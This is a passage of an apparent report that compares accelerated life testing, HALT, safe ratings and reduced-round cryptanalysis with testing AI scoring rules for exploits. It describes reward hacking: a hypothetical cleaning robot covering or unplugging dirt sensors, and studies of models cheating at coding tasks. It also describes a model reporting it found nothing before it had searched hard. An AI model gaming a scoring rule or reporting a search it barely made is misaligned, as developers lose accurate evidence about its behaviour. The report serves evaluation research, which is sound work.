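Suppose the designers of the cleaning robot see it hang a cloth over the dirt sensor and respond by deducting points whenever the sensor goes dark. They repeat the test, and the robot no longer covers the sensor. It might still earn a high score by pushing dirt to a part of the room outside the sensor's range. If the search misses that behavior in both tests, the repaired rule will pass.

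The deployed AI system usually receives the repairs, whereas the Comets in service did not receive the strengthening that the overload gave the test fuselage. The AI system's improvement is therefore real, but it may be limited to the places where the developers looked, just as the overload strengthened only the metal it stretched.

MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied models that had learned to cheat at coding tasks. They gave one such model safety training built on ordinary chat-style requests, then tested whether the repair spread beyond the situations used in training. The model behaved well in chat-style tests but still misbehaved as an agent carrying out tasks with software tools. A developer who ran only the chat tests would have concluded that the training had worked. Safety training on a wider range of situations was more effective.

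Zeng and colleagues found a similar limit in repaired scoring programs. A stronger model that had taken no part in the repairs could still cheat in most attempts. Without testing this second model, they could have measured only how well the programs resisted cheating by the model that had guided the repairs.

AI developers could take a precaution similar to the 1956 rule by keeping some tasks and at least one attacker out of the repair process and using them only for the final test. This would prevent developers from mistaking a repair of known exploits for evidence about unknown ones, though it would not solve the problem of models that recognize tests. If developers repair new exploits found in the final test, they will need fresh tasks and another attacker to test the result.

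## Electronics under heat and vibration: predicting life and finding weak points

Engineers can fit years of flights into a fatigue test lasting months by leaving out the hours of cruising between one pressurization and the next. They can't do this with an electronic part that runs all day, because it has no idle hours. To learn in weeks how long the part will last, they usually run it at a higher temperature or voltage than it will meet in service, then use a formula to estimate its life under service conditions. Alternatively, they heat and shake the part until something breaks, then repair the weak point, without trying to predict the part's life.

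### Testing hot and extrapolating down

A test that predicts life starts from a known failure mechanism. According to Escobar and Meeker, engineers run groups of units at several raised levels of a stress that speeds up this mechanism, and record when each unit fails. They then fit a lifetime distribution, which describes how failure times vary between units under the same stress, and an acceleration model, a formula that relates lifetime to stress. They use the formula to predict the distribution at the stress expected in service.

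In one example, an electronic device had to run at 10 °C for up to 30,000 hours, or about three and a half years. None of the 30 units tested at 10 °C failed, while 10 of 100 failed at 40 °C, 9 of 20 at 60 °C and 14 of 15 at 80 °C. The analysis fitted a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the lifetimes follow a bell curve. It assumed that heat moves this curve toward shorter lives without changing its width, so a given rise in temperature divides every unit's lifetime by the same number. Every failure occurred at least 30 degrees above the service temperature, so the prediction for 10 °C depends heavily on the formula relating temperature to lifetime.

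The assumption that lifetimes spread equally at every stress level can also be wrong. In metal fatigue, lifetimes typically vary more at low stress than at high stress. An engineer who ignores this may expect the weakest units in service to last longer than they will.

Sometimes nothing fails even at raised stress, so engineers measure gradual damage instead. In a test of light-emitting diodes at six temperatures and two currents, every unit was still working at the end. The analysts defined failure as dimming to 60 percent of the original light output, then extrapolated from each diode's measured dimming to estimate when it would reach that level.

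### The Arrhenius acceleration factor

Many electronic parts fail because of a slow chemical reaction, and heat speeds reactions up. The chemist Svante Arrhenius found the usual formula for this effect by experiment in the late 1800s. Engineers use it to calculate the acceleration factor:

AF = exp[(Ea/k)(1/Tuse − 1/Ttest)]

AF is the lifetime at the service temperature divided by the lifetime at the test temperature, and exp means 2.718 raised to the power in brackets. Tuse and Ttest are the service and test temperatures in kelvin, which is degrees Celsius plus 273.15. Boltzmann's constant, k, relates temperature to energy and equals 0.00008617 electronvolts (eV) per kelvin. Ea is the activation energy in electronvolts. For a simple reaction, it is the minimum energy the reaction needs. The higher Ea is, the more a given rise in temperature speeds up the reaction.

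Suppose a part will run at 55 °C (328.15 K) and engineers test it at 125 °C (398.15 K). The inverse temperatures differ by 0.000536, and dividing by k gives 6.22, so the acceleration factor is exp(6.22 × Ea).

| Activation energy | Acceleration factor | Service at 55 °C represented by 1,000 hours at 125 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 eV | 6.5 | About 9 months |
| 0.7 eV | 78 | About 9 years |
| 1.0 eV | 501 | About 57 years |

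The same six weeks in the same oven can thus represent less than a year of service or more than half a century. Engineers estimate the activation energy from tests at several temperatures or from experience with similar parts, and neither method is exact. Escobar and Meeker describe a power component whose activation energy was known from experience only to be between 0.4 and 0.6 eV. For a test at 120 °C and service at 50 °C, the acceleration factor could be between 12.9 and 46.4, so a thousand hours of testing would represent between 18 months and a little over five years of service.

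The formula is also an approximation. Most parts degrade through several chemical steps, each with its own activation energy, and the formula works well only if one slow step controls the overall rate. Engineers can rarely verify this completely. The review quotes R. A. Evans's 1991 comment that acceleration factors of 10 are reasonable but that much larger ones "tend to be figments of the imagination". By that standard, only the first row of the table above is believable without strong independent evidence.

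For voltage, engineers often use the inverse power law, in which the acceleration factor is the test voltage divided by the service voltage, raised to the power n. One manufacturer tested generator insulation that had to withstand 120 volts per millimeter in service, with 15 samples at each of five levels between 170 and 220 volts per millimeter. After 6,480 hours, 39 of the 75 samples had survived, including all 15 at the lowest level. The failures at higher levels gave an estimate of 9 for n, so a sample at 170 volts per millimeter should age (170/120)^9, or about 23, times as fast as in service. If n were 7, the factor would be 11, and if n were 11, it would be 46. Engineers use this law mainly because it has often fitted their data, and no theory of what happens inside the material requires it.

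### When one failure mechanism hides another

Suppose a device can fail in two ways. Mechanism A has an activation energy of 1.0 eV and a median life of 1,000 hours at 125 °C, meaning that it alone would destroy half the devices within that time. Mechanism B has an activation energy of 0.3 eV and a median life of 5,000 hours at 125 °C. In the oven, nearly every device fails from A before B can cause a failure. The engineers multiply 1,000 hours by 501 and predict a median life of 57 years at 55 °C.

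They are right about A. But the lower temperature slows B by a factor of only 6.5, so B destroys half of the devices in under 4 years of service.

| Temperature | Median life from A | Median life from B |
|---|---|---|
| 125 °C | 1,000 hours | 5,000 hours |
| 110 °C | 3,100 hours | 7,000 hours |
| 85 °C | 3 years | 18 months |
| 55 °C | 57 years | 3.7 years |

Testing more devices at 125 °C might not reveal the problem. If lifetimes from each mechanism are lognormal, with about two thirds of them within a factor of 1.65 of the median, B will cause only about 1 failure in 90, and about four out of five tests with 20 devices would contain no failure from B. A second test at 110 °C could mislead the engineers further, because A would still dominate and the two results together would fit the Arrhenius formula very well. B becomes the faster mechanism only below about 96 °C. A test at 85 °C would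 expose it, but would take many months, a delay the engineers were trying to avoid.

A test of an AI objective could hide an exploit in the same way. A strong search might always find that the cleaning robot should hang a cloth over its sensor, because nothing else scores as well. The designers would not learn that a robot without an arm could push the dirt out of the sensor's range.

High stress can also create a failure that would never happen in service. Escobar and Meeker discuss an insulating material that engineers tested at five voltages. Lifetime followed the inverse power law fairly closely at all but the highest voltage, where the samples had probably begun to heat up. The analysts left those results out. They also left out results from the light-emitting diodes tested at the highest temperature and current, where a new kind of failure had appeared. Estimates of service life that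 included those diodes were physically impossible. Excluding data that don't fit is usually bad practice, but in both cases the analysts had evidence that the excluded units were failing from a different cause.

Meeker and Escobar had warned in *Pitfalls of accelerated testing* (1998) that such predictions are dangerous because they all extrapolate beyond the test conditions. Their later review gives several examples. Some parts of copying machines survive more copies when the machine runs faster, so a high-speed test overestimates their life, much as the overload led engineers to overestimate the life of the Comet's cabin. AI developers who run a model through many more trials than usual also raise its rate of use. In another example, analysts of the diode data added a term to their formula to improve its fit at high stress. The new formula predicted that the diodes would fail sooner in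 gentle service than in the harsh test.

A formula can also be wrong in less obvious ways. In a test of metal springs, analysts estimated how many compressions it would take for 10 percent of the springs to fail. The estimate was 900 million if life depended on a power of the distance compressed, and 84 million if it depended exponentially on that distance. The data made the power law more plausible but could not rule out the exponential formula.

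### Four formulas for the same insulator

Chip engineers have argued over a similar choice for decades. A transistor contains an extremely thin insulating layer, the gate oxide, which slowly degrades under an electric field until a conducting path forms and the transistor fails. *Extending Silicon Lifetime* (2025) lists four formulas for how long this takes. In the E model, the field and heat break chemical bonds, and lifetime falls exponentially as the field rises. In the 1/E model, electric current does the damage, and the logarithm of the lifetime is proportional to the inverse of the field. In the root-E model, current also does the damage, but the formula uses the square root of the field. In the power law, which engineers often use for the thinnest layers, electrons cause breakdown by disturbing bonds between silicon and hydrogen.

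A made-up example shows how much the choice of formula matters. Suppose an oxide lasts 10 seconds at a field of 12 million volts per centimeter (MV/cm) and 1,000 seconds at 10 MV/cm. All four formulas can match both results exactly.

| Formula | Predicted life at 11 MV/cm | Predicted life at 5 MV/cm |
|---|---|---|
| E model | 100 seconds | 3 years |
| Root-E model | 95 seconds | 43 years |
| Power law | 90 seconds | 1,300 years |
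| 1/E model | 81 seconds | 32 million years |

Another test at 11 MV/cm would hardly help, because ordinary variation between samples could easily exceed the differences in the middle column. If the chip had to last ten years at 5 MV/cm, it would fail that requirement under the E model and meet it under the other three.

Real oxides have the same problem. *Metrology Development at NIST for Characterizing Wear-out and Reliability*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, compares the E and 1/E models. Both predict similar lifetimes above 10 MV/cm, where engineers run most of their tests, but at lower fields their predictions differ by a factor of more than 10 billion. NIST therefore ran long tests at lower fields, at high temperatures so that the oxides would fail in a reasonable time. This reduces the extrapolation in voltage, but engineers must assume that the extra heat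 does not change how the field damages the oxide.

*Field Acceleration for Oxide Breakdown* (2000), a paper from Bell Labs, reported that experiments at low voltages had produced lifetimes closer to the E model's predictions than to the 1/E model's. This was unwelcome to the industry because the E model predicts much shorter lives. But Croes and Tokei (2010), in *E- and √E-model too conservative to describe low field time dependent dielectric breakdown*, argued that insulators at low fields outlast the predictions of both the E and root-E models. *Current Overview of Statistical Fiber Bundles Model and Its Application* (2021) favors the power law and cites an earlier analysis that found it valid for thin oxides over 12 orders of magnitude, though it acknowledges that an exponential formula fits some of the published data reasonably well.

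The most convincing way to choose between formulas is to run long tests at low fields. *Identification of the (root E+1/E)-dependence* tested a different kind of chip insulator at low fields for more than a year and compared the results with several formulas. A formula combining root-E and 1/E terms, fitted at high fields, predicted the low-field lifetimes best. The paper also estimated the formula's two constants from electrical measurements rather than failure times and got 31 and 14, close to the 32 and 14.5 from the lifetime fit. Both checks are stronger evidence than a good fit at high fields, where the rival formulas fit too.

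Researchers who fit curves to the behavior of reward models under increasing optimization must also choose a formula, but they use it to predict what happens under stronger optimization than any they have run. Chip engineers extrapolate down to the service voltage, so they can check their predictions by running chips at that voltage and waiting.

### A solar panel material that passed its tests

Even with the right formula, a test can mislead if it leaves out a stress that matters. The backsheet of a solar panel is a plastic layer that covers the rear and insulates the wiring. In the 2010s some manufacturers began to make backsheets from polyamide, a family of plastics that includes nylon, because it was cheaper and easier to recycle than the usual materials. One of the first was a three-layer sheet called AAA.

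*Towards validation of combined-accelerated stress testing through failure analysis* (Owen-Bellini, Moffitt and colleagues, 2021) reports that AAA backsheets, a polyamide-based type used on solar panels, began to crack after as little as four years outdoors, and that more than 90 percent had failed within seven. Around 12 gigawatts of panels had used them. A cracked backsheet can cause electric shocks or arcing, so owners often had to replace whole panels. The company that made the sheets had gone bankrupt. Conventional accelerated tests had not predicted the cracking. *Correlation of Advanced Accelerated Stress Testing with Polyamide-Based Photovoltaic Backsheet Field-Failures* attributes this to the tests not applying the necessary stresses in combination or in sequence.

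Owen-Bellini and colleagues tested this explanation on small panels. They kept one at 90 °C in the dark for 2,000 hours and exposed another to ultraviolet light at 45 °C for 1,500 hours. Neither suffered much chemical damage. They put a third through a combined test with ultraviolet light, temperatures from −20 to 90 °C, changing humidity, water spray and pressure on the glass. After 184 days its backsheet had cracked all the way through, although it had received less than a quarter of the second panel's ultraviolet dose and spent fewer hours at 90 °C than the first.

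The researchers concluded that the sheet fails in stages. Ultraviolet light damages the surface and causes tiny cracks. This damage happens much faster when the plastic is warm. The core of the sheet also becomes more crystalline, which probably helps cracks spread. When the panel cools, its layers shrink and stiffen, which pulls the cracks open. In a computer model of the panel, stress in the backsheet was greatest at −20 °C and much lower at 90 °C, when the plastic had softened. A test that stays hot speeds up the chemical damage but removes most of the mechanical load that would reveal it.

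To check whether the combined test was realistic, the team compared its samples with panels that had spent years outdoors in Rome, Bergamo, Changshu in China and Tonopah in Arizona. Infrared measurements showed similar chemical changes in the outdoor and laboratory samples. The cracks matched less well, because in the laboratory they ran above the metal ribbons that connect the solar cells, but in the panels from Rome and Bergamo they ran between the cells. Other researchers have found cracks above the ribbons in outdoor panels, so the laboratory failure does happen in real use, but the test did not reproduce the cracks in these two panels. The team also knew in advance what failure to look for. Choosing the right combination of stresses is harder for a new material whose weakness is unknown.

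*Reliability Growth* (2015), a US National Research Council study of defense equipment, says that accelerated life tests are most useful when one kind of failure predominates and depends on a single stress. Engineers therefore usually apply them to components rather than complete systems. The backsheet was a poor candidate by this standard, even though it was a single component.

### How HALT finds weak points

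Engineers can use highly accelerated life testing (HALT) to find out how a product will fail. Hobbs (2008), in *HALT and HASS The Accepted Quality and Reliability Paradigm*, says he coined the name in 1988, after practicing the method for 18 years as "design ruggedization". He says engineers running HALT want the product to fail, whereas in tests that a manufacturer hopes to pass, they tend to dismiss any failure as the result of excessive stress.

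A typical test uses only a few units. Engineers keep each one running and monitor it while they raise or lower the temperature in steps, switch rapidly between hot and cold, increase the vibration, and finally combine these stresses. If a unit stops working properly but recovers when they reduce the stress, they have found its operating limit. If they increase the stress further and the unit no longer recovers, they have found what a test laboratory's guide, *What Is HALT (Highly Accelerated Life Testing) And Why Perform HALT?*, calls the destruct limit.

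After each failure, the engineers look for its root cause. Electronic Design's *Don’t Let the Cost of HALT Stop You* describes a product that met all its specifications but failed at 60 °C. The engineers traced the fault to a diode in a small power supply. The diode sat near a metal heat sink without touching it, and once they moved it into contact, the product worked up to 90 °C. The cause may be some distance from the part that breaks. When vibration snaps the thin leads of a large capacitor, for example, another laboratory guide, *What Kind Of Failures Occur During HALT?*, suggests putting a drop of adhesive under the capacitor. The engineers then resume the test and look for the next weak point. They stop when most of the assembly has reached the limits of its materials.

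More stress does not always make a fault easier to see. Hobbs describes 13 samples with cracked solder joints, each of which lost contact only at its own combination of temperature and vibration. He adds in *Pitfalls to Avoid in HALT and HASS* that some faults show up only under very gentle vibration. He therefore recommends using harsh stress to turn a hidden flaw into a break, then milder stress across many conditions to detect the break.

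Engineers cannot calculate a product's lifetime from the results. They have usually tested only a few units for a short time, under several stresses at once, and the failures may have different mechanisms that respond differently to each stress. They have also changed the design after each failure, so the final product differs from the one they first tested. Escobar and Meeker point out that this makes it very risky to use the data to predict performance in service.

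Even for a single mechanism, life predictions are extremely sensitive to how quickly damage grows with stress. According to Hobbs, fatigue damage is roughly proportional to the number of stress cycles multiplied by the stress raised to a power, which is between 8 and 12 for most materials. If engineers vibrate a part at four times its service stress, one hour does as much damage as 7.5 years of continuous service if the power is 8, or 1,900 years if it is 12.

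Researchers who study ceramic capacitors also use "HALT" for what this report calls an accelerated life test. *Electrical Degradation in Dielectric and Piezoelectric Oxides* (2024) describes how they raise temperature and voltage, wait for the insulation to break down and extrapolate its lifetime to normal conditions.

### Whether failures far outside the envelope matter

Hobbs claims that almost everything found in HALT "will show up in the field sooner or later". If he is right, a company should care about a failure at 110 °C even if its product will never get hotter than 50 °C.

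His formula for fatigue offers a physical reason. A small void in a solder joint might double the stress on the metal around it. With an exponent of 10, damage builds up there 2^10, or about 1,000, times as fast as in a sound joint. Strong vibration can therefore break the flawed joint after using up about 0.1 percent of the life of the sound ones. The flawed joint would also break first under weaker vibration, but much later. This argument works only if the same mechanism causes failure at both stress levels, so it would not apply to a plastic clip that melts in the test chamber.

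Hobbs also describes a case from his practice in which HALT on four units took a few weeks and found 97 percent of the problems that later appeared in a 16-week test of 12 units under normal conditions. The comparison is unusually informative because the designers had refused to fix any problem until the slower test confirmed it. In another case, a three-hour demonstration on aircraft equipment that had been failing in service reproduced three faults that the manufacturer had tried for years to reproduce without success.

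These cases are good evidence that HALT finds most of the problems that matter, but much weaker evidence that most of its findings matter. HALT could catch 97 percent of the faults that appear in normal use and still produce just as many that never would. In one of Hobbs's cases, a maker of farm equipment had found three weaknesses in long tests under normal conditions. HALT on the original design found all three within hours, plus a fourth. The company fixed all four and the product then passed, so nobody learned whether the fourth would ever have caused trouble. Hobbs sold HALT training and consulting, and his broader claim is hard to check because, he writes, most of the successful companies keep their results secret.

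The National Research Council takes nearly the opposite view, describing HALT as a way to produce failures that are unlikely in normal operation. Fixing such failures can waste a lot of money, as in the needless repair that Escobar and Meeker cite from a 1990 book by the statistician Wayne Nelson. One case cannot show how often this happens, but it refutes the idea that a company should fix every failure it finds.

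Hobbs accepts stresses that never occur in service only if they cause failures that do occur in service, and he says engineers should consider every weakness but need not fix them all. He and Nelson therefore agree that the cause of a failure matters more than the stress at which it appeared. The badly placed diode was a defect at any temperature because it always ran hotter than its designers intended. A hot day, a dusty fan or a slightly weaker diode could have brought the failure within the normal operating range.

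When engineers cannot tell whether a failure is relevant, whether to fix it depends on what the repair costs. Hobbs reports that Hewlett-Packard found in the 1990s that ignoring a weakness typically led to about $10 million in field failures. A $50,000 repair is therefore worthwhile if the chance of such a loss is greater than 1 in 200. A $5 million redesign needs a chance greater than 1 in 2, so it deserves a much more careful investigation first.

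AI developers have less reason than manufacturers to dismiss a weakness found only under extreme conditions, such as an exploit that took an extreme search to find. A manufacturer can often be sure that its product will never reach 110 °C, but a developer who expects stronger systems to work under the same objective can't be sure that those systems will search less hard than the test did.

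## Safes and ciphers, where the load is a skilled attacker

A burglar studies a safe, picks the most promising point and tries something else if the first attempt fails, whereas heat and vibration stress a circuit board without being aimed at its weakest part. An optimizer working on an AI objective behaves more like the burglar. People who test safes and ciphers have long had to deal with this kind of load. They can either describe the attacker precisely or weaken the item until the attackers they have can break it.

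### Burglary ratings for safes

Underwriters Laboratories (UL), an American testing organization, rates burglary-resistant safes under its UL 687 standard. Experienced testers who know how the safe is built try to open its door or make a hole of a few square inches, using only the tools listed for its class. UL counts only the time they spend working on the safe, which it calls the net working time, and excludes time spent resting or planning.

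| Class | What the testers may use | Where they may attack | Net working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL-15 | Hand tools and portable power tools | Door and front | 15 minutes |
| TL-30 | A longer list of such tools | Door and front | 30 minutes |
| TRTL-30x6 | Tools and cutting torches | All six sides | 30 minutes |
| TXTL-60x6 | Tools, torches and explosives | All six sides | 60 minutes |

A TL-30 rating means that skilled people with certain tools failed to get in during 30 minutes. Most burglars know less about the safe than the testers did and would need longer. But a burglar with a torch might need much less time, because the testers didn't have one.

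Owners can compare the rating with how quickly help arrives. If guards respond to an alarm within 10 minutes, a TL-30 safe lasts three times as long as it needs to. Like the safety factor of a wing, this margin applies only to the kind of load in the test. It can also shrink without any change to the safe if someone starts selling a better portable tool.

### Scoring the attacker

The Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards and firewalls, use points to describe how capable an attacker must be. Evaluators look for ways to break the product, then score each attack on the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access and equipment it requires. The total is called the attack potential.

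Suppose an attack takes one expert three weeks and requires confidential design documents, easy access to the product and some specialized equipment. The middle column below gives its score, and the last column gives its score after the documents have leaked and the equipment has become easy to buy.

| Factor | Points at first | Points later |
|---|---|---|
| Time: up to a month | 4 | 4 |
| Expertise: one expert | 6 | 6 |
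| Knowledge of the product | 7 | 0 |
| Access: easy | 1 | 1 |
| Equipment | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 22 | 11 |

A total of 20 to 24 points means only an attacker with "high" potential could succeed. At 11 points, the attack needs only "enhanced-basic" potential, two levels lower. If an AI model then gave an amateur the skill of an expert, the total would fall to 5, in the lowest category, even though the product would be no weaker than when it passed.

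The points are a convention, and nobody has shown that a month of work is worth two thirds as much as an expert's skill. They are still useful because evaluators who assign them have to record what kind of attacker the product resisted. AI developers could do the same by recording which model searched for exploits, how many attempts it made, what actions it could take and whether it could read the scoring code. These records would not provide a unit for search strength, but a later developer could use them to see which conditions had changed.

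### Attacking a cipher with fewer rounds

A cipher uses a secret key to scramble a message so that only someone with the key can read it. Many ciphers repeat a fairly simple scrambling step, called a round. AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, protects much of the world's data. AES-128, the version with a 128-bit key, has 10 rounds. Each round replaces every byte in a 16-byte block using a fixed table, rearranges the bytes, mixes them in groups of four and combines the result with part of the expanded key.

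There are 2^128 possible keys, or about 340 trillion trillion trillion. Cryptanalysts, who study how to break ciphers, look for attacks faster than trying every key. Nasr and Carlini report in *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box* that the best attacks on the full cipher still take about a quarter of the work of trying every key.

Such a result doesn't show how close the cipher is to failing. Designers can't test it against a much better cryptanalyst than any now working, so analysts attack versions of the cipher with fewer rounds. They find the largest number of rounds they can break, and the rounds that remain are the security margin.

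| Version of AES-128 | Work for a leading published attack | Could anyone carry it out? |
|---|---|---|
| 6 rounds | 2^44, published in 2000 | Yes |
| 7 rounds | 2^99 in 2013, then about 2^90 in 2026 | No |
| 10 rounds (the full cipher) | About 2^126 | No |

The 7-round attack is even less practical than its running time suggests, because the attacker must first get the owner of the key to encrypt 2^105 (about 4 × 10^31) messages of the attacker's choosing.

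The margin depends on what counts as a break. AES-128 has a margin of four rounds if an attack must be practical, and three if it must be much faster than trying every key. If any speedup counts, the margin is zero, because the attack that is about four times faster than trying every key covers all 10 rounds. NASA officials similarly changed how safe the shuttle's turbine blades appeared by proposing a new definition of failure, but cryptographers publish the resources each attack requires.

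### How much margin is enough

In *Too Much Crypto* (2019), Aumasson, a cryptographer who helped design BLAKE2, argued that several standard algorithms have far more rounds than they need. Designers sensibly start with a large margin because nobody has yet tried hard to break the new algorithm, but nobody reduces the number of rounds after years of failed attacks. He proposed the changes below, where ChaCha is a cipher and SHA-3 and BLAKE2 are hash functions, which compute a short fingerprint of a message.

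| Algorithm | Standard rounds | Proposed rounds | Speed relative to the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES-128 | 10 | 9 | 1.1 times |
| BLAKE2b | 12 | 8 | 1.5 times |
| SHA-3 | 24 | 10 | 2.4 times |
| ChaCha | 20 | 8 | 2.5 times |

Aumasson argues in part that cryptographers take infeasible attacks too seriously. An attack that needs 2^234 operations officially breaks a cipher with a 256-bit key, but nobody could ever perform that many. Aumasson suggests calling such a cipher "attacked". A cipher would be "wounded" if the best attack needed around 2^100 operations and "broken" at around 2^80. Only wounded or broken ciphers would call for action.

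Aumasson also disputed the old saying that attacks always get better. Known attacks on the major ciphers had improved only slowly, and large advances usually came from new types of attack. Aumasson therefore judged a practical attack on AES, ChaCha, BLAKE2 or Keccak (the algorithm behind SHA-3) highly unlikely.

*6 years after too much crypto* (Aumasson, 2025) reviews the proposals, including 8 rounds for ChaCha, and gives all of them a pass. It acknowledges that ChaCha's designer, Daniel Bernstein, considers 8 rounds too risky. No one had published an attack on 8 rounds, and the best attack on 7 rounds had improved from 2^238 operations to 2^148, which is still impossible to carry out. But that is 2^90 times fewer operations than six years earlier, and 7 rounds is only one short of the proposal. Someone who needs a message to stay secret for 50 years could reasonably find that uncomfortable.

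Aumasson adds that any attack needing more than 2^100 operations or messages will probably remain impossible. That is very likely true of the attack, but someone may find a different one. The best published attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices, needed 2^98 pairs of messages. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found an attack on the same 13 rounds that needs fewer than 2^30 messages and takes less than an hour on a desktop computer. Although the other 11 rounds remain unbroken and analysts have probably studied LEA much less than AES or ChaCha, the result shows that a number that looks permanently out of reach may reflect only the best method found so far.

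The dispute hardly matters in practice for AES, which Aumasson concedes already runs so fast on modern hardware that removing a round gains nothing meaningful. The case for fewer rounds is stronger where speed is valuable and a break would do little damage, as in some random number generators. *Too Much Crypto explained*, which GPT 5.5 drafted and Aumasson heavily edited, compares excessive rounds to building every highway bridge to carry a fleet of aircraft carriers. The comparison is fair about wasted resources but less convincing about risk, because attackers, unlike traffic on a bridge, can spend decades looking for new ways to break a cipher.

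### Weakening a scoring rule

AI developers also lack the stronger attacker they want to test against, so they could use the cryptanalysts' method. They would remove parts of a scoring rule until today's optimizers exploit it, then count how many more parts the full rule has than the exploited version.

Suppose the cleaning robot's designers install 20 dirt sensors. Each minute, the robot now earns 100 points minus the highest reading. Honest cleaning still earns about 4,000 points in an hour. Covering a sensor takes two minutes, and the robot earns nothing until it has covered all of them. For simplicity, assume it either cleans or covers sensors, but not both.

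Covering one sensor earns the robot 5,800 points. With five sensors, it loses 10 minutes and earns 5,000. With nine it earns 4,200, which is still more than cleaning earns, but with 11 it earns only 3,800, which is less. A strong optimizer should exploit the rule if there are nine or fewer sensors and clean the floor if there are more than 10. The full rule seems to have a comfortable margin of about 10 sensors.

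The designers learn more from this test than from running the optimizer on the full rule alone. If they had tested only with 20 sensors, they would have seen a clean floor, but they would not have learned how close the robot was to cheating or whether their optimizer could find the exploit.

The method works best when the parts are alike, as the rounds of a cipher nearly are. But a real scoring rule may combine a test suite, a second model that grades the work and a limit on running time. Removing the time limit weakens the rule in a different way from removing the grader, so a count of the remaining parts would mean very little.

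### How a margin can vanish

Now suppose a better optimizer finds that all 20 sensors share a power cable. The robot pulls out the plug in two minutes, and every sensor reads 0. It earns 5,800 points, as it did with a single sensor, and would earn the same with 200. The designers had correctly measured the margin against covering sensors, but unplugging them is a different exploit that extra sensors do nothing to prevent.

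SIKE, a method for agreeing on secret keys, was a candidate in a search by NIST, the US standards institute, for post-quantum cryptography, which should resist both quantum and ordinary computers. Its designers intended the smallest version to be about as hard to break as AES-128, and analysts' best attacks were consistent with that. In 2022 the mathematicians Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke it in about an hour, using a theorem that another mathematician had published in 1997.

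Earlier attacks on SIKE were essentially long searches, and larger parameters made them longer. Castryck and Decru instead exploited extra information that SIKE's users had to publish along with their public keys. Their program broke the smallest version of SIKE in about one hour and the largest, which should have been astronomically harder, in about 21 hours, so no practical increase in size would have saved the scheme.

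A wing that holds a large load will also hold a smaller one, but attackers can't be ranked on a single scale as loads can. SIKE's security margin was based on the effort needed to break it with the best known method. A thousand analysts using that method for a century would not have broken it, but two people with a different method did so on an ordinary computer.

### What AI models found in published ciphers

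In July 2026 Anthropic described using Claude Mythos Preview as a cryptanalyst. One target was HAWK, a candidate for a post-quantum digital signature, which lets a recipient check who sent a message. HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. The model found a better attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. It discovered a hidden symmetry in the mathematical structure behind the keys, which cut the work needed to break the small version, HAWK-256, by a factor of about 67 million, from 2^64 operations to 2^38.

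The attack on HAWK was less destructive than the one on SIKE. The computation it requires still grows exponentially with key size, so HAWK's designers could have restored the lost security by doubling the key size. But they had created HAWK to be more efficient than its rivals, and larger keys would have removed most of that advantage. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* (2026), wrote that HAWK had once had a real chance of becoming a standard but now very likely would not become one.

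Green found it especially worrying that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics. Green said the model had applied known tools much more thoroughly than anyone before. This complicates the lesson of SIKE, because more searching can produce a new idea, even though a new idea isn't just a stronger version of an old attack. HAWK's apparent margin had depended on experts leaving part of the available search undone.

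Green expects ciphers like AES to hold up better than public-key systems, the family that includes digital signatures. A cipher's designers can make it as messy as they like, but a public-key system needs a mathematical problem that is easy in one direction and hard in the other, with a secret shortcut for the owner of the key. Such problems have a lot of structure for an attacker to use, and too few people have studied them for anyone to be sure that no better attacks exist.

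The AES result fits this view. The best earlier attack on 7 rounds had to guess nine bytes of key material. The model found a way to avoid guessing one of them, which cut the number of guesses by a factor of 256. Counting the extra work this required and some other savings, Nasr and Carlini estimate the total work at 2^89.3 to 2^91.4, about 200 to 800 times less than before. The attack still reaches only 7 rounds, so the margin in rounds did not change.

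One day after Anthropic's announcement, Bao, Guo and colleagues (2026) submitted a separate improvement to the same 2013 attack in *The Cross-ratio Property and Its Use for Cryptanalysis of Round-reduced AES*. They also exploited the algebra behind the cipher's fixed table. They found it surprising that analysts understood this algebra well but had not examined its use in attacks of this kind. The years without progress on this heavily studied cipher were partly a result of where analysts had looked.

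Nobody can check the AES attack by running it, so Nasr and Carlini weakened the cipher a second time, keeping the 7 rounds but shrinking each block from 16 bytes to four 6-bit pieces. The complete attack worked on this smaller version. They also timed the main steps of the full-size attack and wrote a computer-checked proof of one key property. According to Anthropic, two researchers needed nearly a month to gain confidence in a method the model had found in a week.

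The same project shows that an AI model used as the load in a test may report finding nothing before it has searched hard. In the first runs, the model reported that it had found nothing in AES "because there's nothing easy to find". The researcher told it to look for genuinely new ideas, and repeated this when it drifted toward easier targets. It then found the attack. If Anthropic had accepted the first report, it would have recorded a resistance that the model had barely tested. A developer who asks a model to find exploits in a scoring rule and is told there are none has the same problem, because the model may have barely looked.

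*Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) also reports this behavior, and finds that models often give up when earlier papers say an approach won't work. The team had AI agents first break a reduced version of an algorithm in practice, so that a simple program could confirm the result, and then move up to more rounds. The agents found two different messages with the same fingerprint under six rounds of a Keccak variant with half the internal state of SHA-3, which solved a public challenge that had stood for 15 years. Running the models for this and 12 other results cost less than $1,000, not counting the computing power for the attacks.

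Researchers have also begun to measure AI attackers systematically. *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (Schneier, 2026) describes CryptanalysisBench, a set of cryptographic schemes. Its makers offer it partly as a way to test new designs before deployment. Models working on it found a previously unknown attack on one scheme and an error in the published security proof of another.

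### The undisclosed weaknesses of December 2026

All of these results concerned proposed schemes or weakened versions. On December 2, 2026, three US agencies announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in cryptography already in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quotes the agencies as saying that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) did not identify the affected systems or describe the discoveries.

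Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics, and are unrelated to Anthropic's recent papers on lattice cryptography. The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, so the public doesn't know which schemes are weaker than experts thought, or by how much.

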